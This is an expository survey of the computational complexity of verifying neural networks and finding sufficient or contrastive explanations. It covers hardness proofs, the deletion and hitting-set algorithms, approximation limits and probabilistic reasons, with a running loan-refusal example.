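The first gap concerns membership in NP. Katz and colleagues proposed the violating input as the short proof, but they did not show that some violating input has a short description, and a real number can have infinitely many digits. Sälzer and Lange use a list that records whether each ReLU is active (it passes its value on unchanged) or inactive (it outputs 0). Given this list, the network is a linear function, so finding a violating input means solving a system of linear inequalities, which takes polynomial time. Therefore, if a violating input exists, there is one with only polynomially many digits. The difficulty comes from the number of possible lists.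 A network with r ReLUs has at most 2ʳ of them, so verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed bound.

The second gap concerns hardness. If inputs can take values between 0 and 1, the translation from formulas to networks can fail. For the unsatisfiable four-clause formula above, the input (½, ½) makes all four first-layer units 0, and the network outputs 1. Katz and colleagues tried to exclude such inputs by requiring that relu(ε − x) + relu(x + ε − 1) be at most ε for each input x, where ε is a small number. But this expression is 0 at x = ½, so the requirement does not exclude that value. Sälzer and Lange instead require relu(½ − x) + relu(x − ½) − ½ to equal 0, which is true only for x = 0 and x = 1. A later version of the paper by Katz and colleagues also closes this gap.

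The problem remains NP-hard for very simple networks. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, Sälzer and Lange construct a network with a single hidden layer and a single output,

Σᵢ [relu(½ − xᵢ) + relu(xᵢ − ½)] − Σⱼ relu(1 − sum of the literals in clause j).

On inputs between 0 and 1, the first sum is at most n/2, and it reaches n/2 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. The second sum is 0 only if every clause is satisfied. So the output can reach n/2 exactly when the formula is satisfiable. They also show that the problem remains NP-hard even when every weight and bias is one of three numbers, −c, 0 and d, for any positive fractions c and d. In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan and colleagues add that verification is NP-hard even for networks with one real input and one output.

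That last result contrasts with the case of binary features, where d free features never require more than 2ᵈ runs. With d free real-valued inputs, the obvious method goes through every region on which the network is linear. A network with ℓ layers and at most n units per hidden layer has on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) such regions. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that deciding whether the output is ever positive is W[1]-hard with d as the parameter, even with one hidden layer. So d probably cannot be moved out of the exponent of n. They also concluded from the Exponential Time Hypothesis that the obvious method is essentially optimal. That conclusion no longer follows, because the algorithm described in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* refuted the hypothesis in October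 2026. The W[1]-hardness result does not depend on the hypothesis.

### Rounding and noise

Real computers round numbers, so a proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not hold for the network as it runs. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) found that verifying networks with rounded arithmetic can be PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and it contains NP, coNP and Σ₂ᵖ.

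*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) shows that rounding does not by itself make verification harder. Verification is still NP-complete if the network's weights are already in the rounded format. It becomes harder when the conditions refer to individual bits of the inputs and outputs and the number format is a separate part of the instance, where ten digits are enough to specify a format with a billion bits per number. With linear conditions, the problem is NP-complete in all these settings. Fixing some features and asking whether the output crosses a threshold needs only linear conditions, so rounding should not make sufficient reasons defined this way harder to check.

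The hard networks in these proofs have carefully chosen weights. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, studies whether a little random noise would make them easy to verify, adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 1/2048 to every weight and bias. If some exact verifier had polynomial expected running time on the noisy version of every network, randomised algorithms could solve every NP problem quickly with a small chance of error, which researchers consider very unlikely.

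The proof uses formulas with m clauses that are either satisfiable or have at least a tenth of their clauses false under every assignment. Telling these two cases apart is NP-hard. Soltanalian turns each formula into a network whose largest output is m/3 in the first case and at most 3m/10 in the second. This gap and the combined effect of the noise both grow in proportion to m, but the noise is small enough that the answer stays the same with probability at least 1 − e^(−m/8). The theorem covers the noisy versions of the worst networks, so typical trained networks may still be easy to verify.

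### Questions harder than a check

Some questions about networks are harder than checking a sufficient reason because they add a search to the check. For example, an attacker who tampers with training data can plant a backdoor, so that setting a small patch of pixels to certain values, called a trigger, forces the network to give the attacker's chosen output whatever the rest of the image shows. In the lender's network, setting features 1 and 2 to 1 has this effect. Checking a known trigger is the same kind of task as checking a sufficient reason. But Wurm (2026) proves in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that deciding whether a given patch has a trigger is Σ₂ᵖ-complete if each pixel in the patch has a finite list of possible values. Under standard assumptions, a polynomial number of calls to a verifier is therefore not enough to decide it.

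Many other properties, such as monotonicity and counterfactual fairness, are no harder to check than a sufficient reason. Monotonicity means, for example, that an applicant's risk score never falls when a risk factor rises. Counterfactual fairness, in Wurm's version, means that changing a protected attribute never changes the classification. Both are coNP-complete to check for ReLU networks, so existing verifiers can check them if engineers translate the question into a suitable form.

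Checking also becomes harder when the weights themselves are uncertain, for example because of faulty memory or imprecise analog hardware. Wurm shows that it is then ∃ℝ-complete to decide whether some combination of weights and inputs produces a given kind of output. The class ∃ℝ contains the problems that reduce to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, and it includes all of NP. The problem is ∃ℝ-complete even for networks without ReLUs, for which ordinary verification takes polynomial time, because units with unknown weights multiply unknowns by each other, so the equations are no longer linear as they are with known weights.

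In *Computational Complexity of Soundness Verification for Neural Networks*, Sirri (2025) considers networks trained to recognise satisfiable formulas, an NP-complete problem. Such a network is sound if every formula it accepts has a satisfying assignment, even if it rejects some satisfiable formulas. Verifying soundness is complete for Π₂ᵖ, the class of problems that become Σ₂ᵖ problems when their "yes" and "no" answers are swapped.

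### Deleting one feature at a time

Explaining a particular output does not require a search for suitable values, because the input already supplies them. The complete input is always a sufficient reason, so an algorithm can start there and remove features that are not needed. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, give the standard procedure, which others had used in similar forms:

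1. Let S contain every feature.
2. Take the features in some order. For each feature i, ask a verifier whether S without i is still a sufficient reason.
3. If it is, remove i from S permanently. If it is not, keep i.

This takes n checks for n features, although there are 2ⁿ possible sets. The algorithm runs as follows on applicant 1111, taking the features in numerical order.

| Feature tested | Features still fixed during the test | Is refusal forced? | Result |
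|---|---|---|---|
| 1, low income | 2, 3, 4 | Yes | Remove 1 |
| 2, high debt | 3, 4 | Yes | Remove 2 |
| 3, missed payment | 4 | No; 0001 is approved | Keep 3 |
| 4, no guarantor | 3 | No; 0010 is approved | Keep 4 |

The algorithm returns {3, 4}, one of the two subset-minimal reasons for this refusal.

The algorithm returns a subset-minimal reason R for every network and input. R is sufficient because S is sufficient at the start and the algorithm removes a feature only if the remaining features are still sufficient. R also contains no superfluous feature. Suppose R without some feature i were sufficient, and let T be the contents of S when the algorithm tested i. The algorithm never puts features back, so T without i contains every feature in R without i. Adding features to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient, so T without i would also be sufficient, and the algorithm would have removed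 i. Removing several features from R also leaves an insufficient set, because otherwise putting all but one of them back would give a sufficient set missing only one feature, which is impossible.

The proof relies on a sufficient set of features remaining sufficient when more are added. It therefore doesn't apply to probabilistic sufficient reasons, which can become invalid when a feature is added. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues use a definition in which the free features may vary only within a small distance of their actual values, and the proof still works there.

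For each feature in R, the failed test for removing it produces a counterexample, an input that agrees with x on the rest of R but gets a different output. Anyone can run the network on these inputs to confirm that nothing in R is superfluous. There is no such quick way to confirm that R is sufficient.

The tests usually need more computation as the algorithm proceeds. With binary features, the first test leaves one feature free and needs only one new run, while the twentieth leaves at most twenty free and needs at most about a million runs. Later tests can require a verifier, which may run out of time. If the algorithm keeps a feature whenever that happens, the final set is still sufficient but may contain unnecessary features.

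### Why the order matters

If the algorithm tests features 3 and 4 of applicant 1111 first, it returns {1, 2} instead of {3, 4}. It can return any subset-minimal reason R if it first tests all the features outside R. Each of those tests succeeds because R stays fixed, and afterwards no feature of R can be removed. A lender that already knows a subset-minimal reason it prefers can therefore show the applicant that reason by choosing the order of the tests.

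The order also affects the length of the explanation. For example, a network that computes "x₁ or (x₂ and x₃)" outputs 1 on the input 111. If the algorithm tests x₁ first, it removes x₁, because x₂ and x₃ still force the output. It then has to keep both x₂ and x₃, because 001 and 010 give the output 0. The result, {2, 3}, is subset-minimal but not minimum, because {1} is enough.

In this example every order that does not begin with x₁ gives {1}, so a random order would probably work. For some other networks, a random order usually fails. Suppose a network with 100 inputs outputs 1 if x₁ is 1 or if at least ten of the other 99 inputs are 1, and suppose all features of the input are 1. Again {1} is a sufficient reason. But if x₁ is among the first 90 features tested, at least ten of the others are still fixed then, so the algorithm removes x₁ and ends with ten features. In a random order this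 happens with probability 90%. A good order would avoid the problem, but researchers believe that no algorithm can find a minimum reason for every network with a polynomial number of checks.

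## How hard is it to find the shortest explanation?

The deletion algorithm can return a reason with ten features when one would suffice, if it tries to delete features in an unlucky order. Theorists study the search for a shortest reason as a yes/no question, asking whether the output has a sufficient reason with at most k features for a given k. For contrastive reasons, the question is whether changing at most k features can alter the output.

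Barceló and colleagues worked out the complexity of both questions for perceptrons, free binary decision diagrams and ReLU networks. A perceptron, the simplest of the three, has no hidden layers and outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias is at least 0. A free binary decision diagram tests one feature at a time and branches on its value, as a decision tree does, but its branches may rejoin, and no path tests the same feature twice. The researchers also classified the complexity of two related tasks, checking a given sufficient reason and counting how many of the inputs that share certain feature values get the output 1.

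| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k features alter the output? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| How many inputs with these features get the output 1? | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

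The problem in every row is at least as hard for networks as for the other models. Finding a shortest reason is easier for perceptrons than for diagrams, but counting is easier for diagrams. Counting is hard for perceptrons because it includes counting the subsets of a list of numbers whose sum is within a given limit.

### The smallest change

The reduction from Vertex Cover shows that the smallest change is hard to find for networks. It needs only a network with one input per vertex and one hidden unit per edge. The unit for the edge between u and v computes relu(1 − x_u − x_v), which is 1 if both endpoints are 0, and 0 otherwise. The last layer sums the hidden units' outputs, negates the sum and applies the step function. The network therefore outputs 1 exactly when every edge has at least one endpoint set to 1.

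A smallest change to the all-zero input is then a smallest vertex cover. One example is the graph with five vertices and the edges 1–2, 1–3, 1–4 and 4–5.

| Inputs changed to 1 | Edges that no chosen vertex touches | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1–2, 1–3, 1–4, 4–5 | 0 |
| 1 | 4–5 | 0 |
| 4 | 1–2, 1–3 | 0 |
| 1 and 4 | None | 1 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | None | 1 |

Changing inputs 1 and 4 is enough. At least two changes are needed because the edges 1–2 and 4–5 share no endpoint. The set {2, 3, 4} is also a subset-minimal contrastive reason, since changing any of these inputs back to 0 leaves an edge with neither endpoint changed. An algorithm that only discards unnecessary changes could therefore stop at these three.

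The problem is in NP because the changed input is a short proof that a computer can check by counting the differences from the original input and running the network once.

For graphs, it is easy to find a vertex cover at most twice as large as the smallest. The algorithm picks any edge not yet covered, takes both endpoints, and repeats. The smallest cover must contain at least one endpoint of each edge picked, so the result is at most twice its size.

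For networks in general, no polynomial-time algorithm can give a comparable guarantee unless P = NP. Any formula with n variables that is false when they are all 0 can be turned into a network with n³ extra inputs, which outputs 1 if the formula is true or if all the extra inputs are 1. If the formula is satisfiable, changing at most n inputs of the all-zero input alters the output. Otherwise, altering the output requires changing all n³ extra inputs. An algorithm that always came within a factor of n of the smallest change could therefore decide satisfiability by telling these cases apart. With more extra inputs, the same argument rules out any guarantee of the form N^(1−ε), where N is the total number of inputs and ε is any positive constant.

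### The shortest sufficient reason

For a network f and an input x, the two questions have different logical forms:

The smallest-change problem is to decide whether some input z differs from x in at most k features and has f(z) ≠ f(x).

The shortest-reason problem is to decide, given a network f, an input x and a number k, whether there is a set S of at most k features such that f(z) = f(x) for every input z that agrees with x on S.

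The first question is only whether two things exist, and a short proof can supply both. For the second question, a proof can name S, but checking that every z gives the same output is coNP-complete. A Σ₂ᵖ question typically has this form, asking whether there is a choice that makes the result "yes" whatever happens next.

With a verifier, an engineer could try every set of k features. For an image with 784 pixels, this takes about 80 million calls when k is 3, and about 2 × 10²² when k is 10. Because the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, probably no method can always solve it with a polynomial number of calls.

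The hardness proof starts from Shortest Implicant Core, which Christopher Umans had shown to be Σ₂ᵖ-complete. An instance consists of a formula that is an OR of ANDs, a limit k, and a set of variable settings (the core) that forces the formula to be true. The question is whether some subset of at most k of those settings also forces it to be true.

This problem is almost the same as finding a shortest reason, except that it starts from the core instead of a full input. But a network's input has to give a value to every variable, including those outside the core, and one of those variables may allow a shorter reason. Consider the formula "(a and b) or c" with the core a = 1, b = 1. Neither setting alone forces the formula to be true, so for k = 1 the answer is no. But if the reduction fills in c = 1, then {c} is a sufficient reason with one feature, and the answer changes to yes.

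Barceló and colleagues block such shortcuts by making k + 1 copies of the formula and joining them with AND. The copies share the core variables, but each has its own version of every other variable. For k = 1 the example becomes

((a and b) or c₁) and ((a and b) or c₂).

On the input where all four variables are 1, no single feature is now sufficient, because fixing c₁ does not affect the second copy. In general, any set of at most k features leaves at least one copy with none of its own variables fixed. If the set is sufficient, its core variables alone must force that copy to be true, so they also force the original formula to be true. Conversely, core settings that force the original formula to be true also force every copy to be true. So the network built from the copies has a sufficient reason with at most k features exactly when the answer to the original question is yes.

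In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) extend the result to real-valued inputs. They add units that measure each input's distance from 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, and connect them so that the network keeps its original answer whenever any input is not exactly 0 or 1. Real values then add no new counterexamples, so the shortest reason is the same as in the binary case.

The duality between sufficient and contrastive reasons gives a method that usually avoids trying every set. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that methods for finding minimum reasons rely on smallest hitting sets. Such a method keeps a list of known contrastive reasons. In each round, it finds a smallest set of features that includes at least one from every reason on the list, then uses a verifier to check whether that set is a sufficient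 reason. If it isn't, the features that differ between x and the verifier's counterexample form a new contrastive reason, which the method adds to the list.

For a network that computes "x₁ or (x₂ and x₃)", on the input 111, the method could run as follows:

1. The list is empty, so the first candidate is the empty set. The verifier returns 000, which adds {1, 2, 3} to the list.
2. The candidate {2} hits that set. The verifier returns 010, which adds {1, 3}.
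3. The candidate {3} hits both sets. The verifier returns 001, which adds {1, 2}.
4. Only {1} hits all three sets with a single feature. The verifier confirms that it is sufficient.

The first candidate to pass is a minimum reason, because every sufficient reason must include at least one element of each set on the list, and no set smaller than the candidate does. Finding each candidate can be NP-hard, and the number of rounds can grow faster than any polynomial, again under standard assumptions.

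### Perceptrons, trees and rulebooks

For a perceptron, ranking the features is enough to find the shortest explanation, without a search. Suppose the output is 1. Barceló and colleagues define the importance of a feature as its weight if its value is 1, and as minus its weight if its value is 0. In the worst case, each free feature takes the value that gives the lower score. Fixing a feature with positive importance therefore raises the lowest possible score by exactly its importance, and fixing any other feature has no effect. The algorithm fixes features from most to least important until the lowest possible score reaches 0, which guarantees the output with as few features as possible.

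For instance, let the weights be 5, −4, 3 and 1, the bias −3 and the input 1011. The score is 5 + 3 + 1 − 3 = 6, so the output is 1, and the importances are 5, 4, 3 and 1. With every feature free, the lowest score is −7, on the input 0100. Fixing feature 1 raises it to −2, and fixing feature 2 as well raises it to 2, so {1, 2} is a sufficient reason. Fixing a single feature raises the lowest score by at most 5, so no smaller set is sufficient. The same ranking also gives the smallest change that flips the output. Changing feature 1 lowers the actual score from 6 to 1, and changing feature 2 as well lowers it to −3.

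The deletion algorithm can also use this ranking: if it tests the least important features first, it always ends with a minimum reason. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) adapts the ranking to linear models that decline to answer when the score is between two thresholds. To explain a positive answer, the method takes features until the lowest possible score is above the upper threshold, rather than above 0.

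For a decision tree, a computer can quickly check whether a set of features is a sufficient reason, but finding a smallest one is hard. Each leaf gives an output, and an input reaches a leaf only if it has the values that the path to the leaf requires. Each leaf with the opposite output therefore has a list of features whose values in the actual input differ from those its path requires. Changing every feature on one list sends the input to that leaf, so the shortest list is the smallest change that flips the output. A sufficient reason has to block every such leaf, so it must contain a feature from every list. Finding a smallest set that does this is a hitting-set problem.

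Hitting-set problems are NP-hard in general, and Barceló and colleagues prove that they remain NP-hard for the lists that come from a tree. Their proof uses graphs whose edges are arrows that never form a loop. A dominating set of such a graph is a set of vertices with an arrow from at least one member to each vertex outside the set. Deciding whether the graph has a dominating set of at most k vertices is NP-complete.

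Their tree has one feature per vertex, and the input to explain is 1 in every feature. The vertices are numbered so that every arrow goes from a lower number to a higher one. The tree checks the features from the highest number down and outputs 1 if all of them are 1. As soon as it finds a 0 at some vertex i, it checks the vertices with arrows to i and outputs 1 only if at least one of them is 1. Each leaf with output 0 therefore gives a list of one vertex i and all the vertices with arrows to i. For the arrows 1→2, 1→3 and 3→4, the lists are {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {3, 4}. A set contains a vertex from every list exactly when it is a dominating set, and {1, 3} is one of the two smallest in this example.

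The same model can be easy to explain for one output and hard for the other. In comments published by NeurIPS, a reviewer of the paper by Barceló and colleagues gives the example of formulas that are an OR of ANDs without negations. The lender's rules have this form. If the lender had a longer list of pairs of problems and refused anyone with both problems in any pair, a shortest sufficient reason for a refusal would be any pair that applies to the applicant. To explain the approval of an applicant with none of the problems, the lender would have to cite at least one absent problem from every pair, and citing as few as possible is Vertex Cover again. The reviewer describes such formulas as easily interpretable, and doubts that the difficulty of finding a minimum reason is a good measure of interpretability.

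### Is a nearly shortest reason easier to find?

The reviewer also saw no clear need for a reason to be minimum. A reader may find a reason with six features as useful as one with five. But a reason with hundreds of features is of little use if five would do, so it matters whether an algorithm can guarantee a reason close to the minimum size.

For decision trees, a simple method repeatedly picks the feature that appears on the most lists not yet hit. A standard result on hitting sets guarantees that the reason it finds is at most 1 + ln m times as long as the shortest, where m is the number of leaves with the opposite output. For a thousand such leaves, that is a factor of about eight. In *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees*, Kozachinskiy (2023) proved that no comparable guarantee is possible in polynomial time for reasons that allow exceptions, under an assumption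 slightly stronger than P ≠ NP.

For networks, even a very weak guarantee is out of reach without exceptions. One construction starts from a formula with n variables and the question of whether it is always true, which is coNP-complete. Replace each variable by a block of m features, and let the variable be true when an odd number of features in its block are 1. Add one more feature, y, and build a network that outputs 1 when y is 1 and the formula is true. The input to explain has y = 1 and gives the output 1. (If the formula is false when all its variables are false, the question is already settled. Otherwise every feature in the blocks can be 0.)

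If the formula is always true, {y} is a sufficient reason. If it is not, a set that leaves at least one feature free in every block is not sufficient, because the free features can give the variables a combination of values that makes the formula false. In that case, every sufficient reason must contain y and at least one whole block, so it has at least m + 1 features. The shortest reason therefore has either one feature or more than m, and telling these cases apart is coNP-hard. Since m can be a large power of n, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a reason within a factor of N^(1−ε) of the shortest, where N is the number of features, unless P = NP. Returning the complete input comes within a factor of N whenever the shortest reason is not empty.

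The construction also shows that the problem remains hard when we look only for very short reasons. It is coNP-hard even with k = 1, so unless P = NP, it is not fixed-parameter tractable with k as the parameter.

An engineer with a verifier could solve these instances with one call, by checking {y}. To find out whether verifiers make approximation easy in general, we need a hardness result at the level of Σ₂ᵖ. In *Improved inapproximability factors for some Σp2 minimization problems*, Dick and Umans (2009) define a problem as hard to approximate within a factor r if it is hard to distinguish instances that have a solution of size at most k from instances whose smallest solution is larger than rk. They note that earlier work proved this for Shortest Implicant Core with r = n^(1−ε), where n is the size of the instance. In *On the Complexity and Inapproximability of Shortest Implicant Problems*,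 Umans (1999) studied the related problem of finding the shortest implicant of a formula without a given core, and showed that trivial approximation algorithms are nearly the best possible.

Bassan and colleagues transfer the first of these results to networks, proving that it is Σ₂ᵖ-hard to approximate the shortest sufficient reason within a factor of n^(½−ε), where n is now the number of features. The exponent drops from nearly 1 to nearly ½ because copying the formula can turn n variables into about n² features. For 784 pixels the square root is 28, so a method with that guarantee could return 280 pixels when the shortest reason has ten. Under standard assumptions, the theorem implies that a polynomial number of verifier calls cannot guarantee even such a loose approximation for every network, though better results are possible on a particular network.

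### Proving that something is unnecessary

A lender might want to claim that no shorter explanation of a refusal exists. *ExplAIner* (2026), which proposes a query language for explaining classifiers, includes a reduction that shows how hard this is to confirm. Given a model, an input with output 1 and a limit k, the reduction adds k + 1 features to the input, all set to 1. The new model outputs 1 if all the added features are 1 or if the original model outputs 1, so the added features together form a sufficient reason. Any set of at most k features leaves at least one added feature free, so it is sufficient only if the original features in it already force the original model to output 1. The added features are therefore a minimum sufficient reason exactly when the original model has no sufficient reason with at most k features.

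For neural networks, it follows that confirming that a reason is minimum is Π₂ᵖ-complete. Under standard assumptions, this is harder than confirming that a reason is sufficient or subset-minimal.

*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) studies which inputs someone can remove from a decision system altogether, for example by deleting a question from an application form. The remaining inputs must determine the correct decision in every case, whereas a sufficient reason only has to determine the decision in one case. In the four-input network, two features are enough to explain the refusal of applicant 1111, but the lender needs all four to decide every application. Simas proves that checking whether a single input is removable is coNP-complete when a Boolean circuit computes the decisions.

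If every combination of input values can occur, deciding whether some set of k inputs is enough is coNP-complete, so looking for the smallest set does not raise the complexity to Σ₂ᵖ. An input is relevant if changing it alone can ever change the decision. The lender must keep every relevant input, and Simas shows that these are always enough, so they form the only smallest set. To prove that this set has more than k members, it is enough to list k + 1 relevant inputs, each with a pair of cases that differ only in that input and get different decisions. The problem is in coNP because such a list is short and easy to check. Explaining a single output is harder because it can have several subset-minimal reasons, such as {1, 2} and {3, 4} for applicant 1111, and an algorithm has to choose among them.

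There is again a choice of which inputs to drop when some combinations of inputs cannot occur. If low income and high debt always went together, the lender could drop either question from the form, but not both. Simas proves that deciding whether k inputs are enough to explain the output is Σ₂ᵖ-complete when a circuit specifies which combinations are possible.

The length of the shortest explanation for a real classifier can also depend on which inputs the explanation must cover. Simas trained a decision tree to recognise handwritten digits from images divided into sixteen blocks, each with four possible levels of brightness. Eleven blocks were enough to preserve the tree's predictions on 510 distinct test inputs. Fifteen were needed to preserve them on all 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) possible inputs, some of which look nothing like handwriting.

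## Does it help to allow exceptions or to ignore unrealistic inputs?

A sufficient reason has to hold for every possible setting of the other features, however rare, so it can be very long. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of image classifiers. An attacker can often change a classifier's output by altering one small patch of a photograph, so a sufficient reason may have to cover most of the picture, even if the object in it is small.

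*Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* gives an example in which allowing a few exceptions shrinks the smallest sufficient reason from 251 features to one. A linear model has 1,000 yes/no features. The first has a weight of 1,000 and each of the others has a weight of 1, and the model outputs 1 if the total reaches 1,250. When all the features are 1, a sufficient reason with no exceptions must contain the first feature and 250 others. If we instead fix only the first feature and choose the rest at random, about 500 of them will be 1, and the total reaches 1,250 with probability above 0.999999.

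A probabilistic sufficient reason allows such exceptions, as long as the output stays the same with probability at least δ. For applicant 1111, with each free feature equally likely to be 0 or 1, the probabilities are as follows.

| Features fixed | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|
| None | 7/16 |
| 1, low income | 5/8 |
| 1 and 3, low income and missed payment | 3/4 |
| 1 and 2, low income and high debt | 1 |

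At δ = 0.6 one feature is enough, while δ = 0.7 requires two.

### Checking one reason

Computing such a probability exactly is a counting problem, and it is #P-hard even for perceptrons. Estimating it is much easier. An engineer can fix the features in the reason, choose the others at random, run the network, and record how often the output stays the same. By Hoeffding's inequality, the estimate after M runs is within t of the true probability with a confidence of at least 1 − 2e^(−2t²M). 18,445 runs are therefore enough for an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, regardless of the number of features or the size of the network.

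Sampling can't replace a verifier when the reason must have no exceptions. If all 18,445 runs give the same output, the engineer can be 95% confident that exceptions make up less than 0.02% of the possible inputs. With 100 free features, there could still be more than 10²⁶ exceptions.

Sampling also doesn't determine which set the engineer should test. A 784-pixel image has about 2 × 10²² sets of ten pixels. About 276,000 runs per set would give 95% confidence that every estimate is within 0.01 of the truth. That is only fifteen times as many runs as a single set needs, but the engineer would have to repeat them for every set.

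### Searching for the shortest reason

Wäldchen and colleagues proved that deciding whether an output has a probabilistic sufficient reason with at most k features is NP^PP-complete for every fixed δ strictly between 0 and 1. Their proof is for Boolean circuits, which ReLU networks can simulate. The NP part corresponds to choosing the set of features, and the PP part to checking whether fixing them preserves the output with probability at least δ.

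The proof reduces from the problem of deciding whether some setting of a formula's first k variables makes it true for more than half of the settings of the rest. In an explanation, the input already supplies the variables' values, so one can choose only which of them to fix. The reduction therefore gives each of the k variables two copies, one with the actual value 0 and one with the actual value 1. Fixing the first copy represents choosing 0, and fixing the second represents choosing 1. Whenever the two copies of some variable differ, an extra random bit reverses the answer half the time. These cases are therefore true with probability exactly ½ and don't affect whether the overall probability exceeds ½.

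In the example formula "a or r", a is the variable to choose. The formula is always true if a = 1, and true half the time if a = 0. Fixing the copy of a that has the value 1 makes the answer true with probability ¾, because half the time the other copy is also 1 and the formula is true, and otherwise the copies differ and the answer is true with probability ½. Fixing the copy with the value 0 gives only ½, and so does fixing both copies, because they then always differ. Fixing neither gives the average of the probabilities from fixing each copy alone, so it can exceed ½ only if one of those does. The rest of the proof adds clauses that make it pointless to fix any other features, and attaches an independent formula that moves the threshold from ½ to δ.

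NP^PP contains Σ₂ᵖ and is believed to be strictly larger, so allowing exceptions seems to make the exact problem harder. But part of the difficulty comes from sets whose probability is very close to δ. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* points out that someone refused a loan would hardly care whether an explanation holds for 95% of similar applicants or for 94.9997%.

Wäldchen and colleagues therefore study a version with a gap γ. An algorithm must answer "yes" if some set of at most k features reaches probability δ, and "no" if no such set reaches even δ − γ. If the highest probability falls between these thresholds, either answer is acceptable. Sampling is now enough to check a set. After 2 ln 3/γ² runs, or 220 runs for a gap of 0.1, comparing the estimate with δ − γ/2 gives the right answer with probability at least ⅔, and more runs can make an error as unlikely as desired.

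This puts the problem in NP^BPP, where BPP is the class of problems that randomised algorithms can solve in polynomial time with an error probability of at most ⅓. If BPP equals P, as most researchers believe, then NP^BPP equals NP. Allowing exceptions helps in this sense, because finding a shortest strict reason is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

Allowing exceptions does not make it easy to find a reason close to the shortest length. Wäldchen and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a reason within a factor of d^(1−α) of the shortest, where d is the number of features and α is any positive constant. This holds even for the version with a gap. Their proof starts from a formula, replaces each variable with an AND of several features, and adds M extra features. The classifier outputs 1 if the formula is true or if all the extra features are 1, and the input to explain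 has every feature set to 1.

For a formula with 20 variables and δ = 0.9, eight features per variable are enough. Fixing all eight makes the variable true, while leaving them free makes it false in 255 of 256 cases. If the formula is satisfiable, we can take a satisfying assignment and fix only the features of the variables it makes true. The formula is then true with probability at least 1 − 20/256, or about 0.92, and the reason has at most 160 features. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the output is 1 only when every extra feature is 1, so leaving even one free lowers the probability to ½ or less. The shortest reason then has at least M features, and M can be any polynomial in the size of the formula.

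This result does not apply to linear models. When the free features are uniformly random, the ranking that finds a shortest strict reason for a perceptron also works for probabilistic reasons. For example, suppose a perceptron has weights 5, −4, 3 and 1 and bias −3, and the input is 1011. The output is 1 with probability ½ if nothing is fixed, ¾ if feature 1 is fixed, and 1 if features 1 and 2 are fixed. The only difficulty is that sampling may not distinguish one of these probabilities from δ if the two are too close. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* therefore picks a random threshold between δ − ε and δ + ε, which is unlikely to be very close to any of the probabilities. With probability 1 − γ (γ is now the chance of failure), its algorithm finds a minimum reason for that threshold in time roughly proportional to d/(ε²γ²). Kozachinskiy's theorem rules out a comparable algorithm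 for decision trees.

### Scores instead of sets

For networks, one can give up guarantees and look for a method that works well in practice. Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, borrow an idea from data compression, where a shorter description of a signal usually means a less accurate reconstruction. They treat the fixed features as a compressed description of the input x, and define its distortion as

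D(S) = E[½(f(x) − f(y))²],

where y agrees with x on S and is random elsewhere. The rate is the number of features in S. For a yes/no classifier the distortion is half the probability that the output changes, so S is a probabilistic sufficient reason exactly when D(S) ≤ (1 − δ)/2. Fixing only the low income of applicant 1111 gives a distortion of 3/16.

To avoid searching through sets of features, the method gives each feature a score s between 0 and 1. It replaces the feature's value with s times the actual value plus (1 − s) times a random one. Gradient descent then adjusts the scores in small steps, each in the direction that most quickly reduces the distortion plus λ times the sum of the scores, where λ is a constant. With a larger λ, fewer features get high scores.

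The method also has to estimate the distortion without running the network many times at every step. It approximates the values entering each layer with a bell curve, computes their mean and variance after the layer, and passes these on to the next. In the four-input network with x₁ fixed at 1, for example, the hidden unit h₁ always equals x₂, so its true average is 0.5, but the bell-curve formula gives about 0.54. Gradient descent can also settle on scores that are far from the best.

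Macdonald and colleagues report that their method outperformed established ones on two sets of images, especially when only a few pixels were kept. The comparison favours their method because it used the same trade-off between rate and distortion that the method is designed to optimise. *Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe* (2021) instead limits the sum of the scores and minimises the distortion within that limit.

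### Why deletion fails

Deletion can fail when used to find probabilistic reasons, because fixing another feature can make the original output less likely. In an example from Wäldchen and colleagues, a classifier labels a photograph of a cat and a dog as "cat". Fixing the cat's pixels may make this label very likely, but fixing the dog's pixels as well makes it less likely.

*On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) gives a small decision tree on which the deletion algorithm fails. The tree has three features and outputs 1 unless exactly two of them are 1. Suppose we want to explain its output on 111 with δ = 5/8. Five of the eight possible inputs get the output 1, so the empty set is already a probabilistic sufficient reason. Fixing any one or two features at 1 lowers the probability to ½, and fixing all three raises it to 1. The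 deletion algorithm starts with all three features, finds that it can't remove any one of them, and returns all three even though none are needed.

Arenas and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a subset-minimal reason for every decision tree and every δ. For strict reasons, deletion solves the same problem in polynomial time. The probabilities are easy to compute for a tree by adding up the shares of inputs that reach each leaf, so the difficulty lies in the search.

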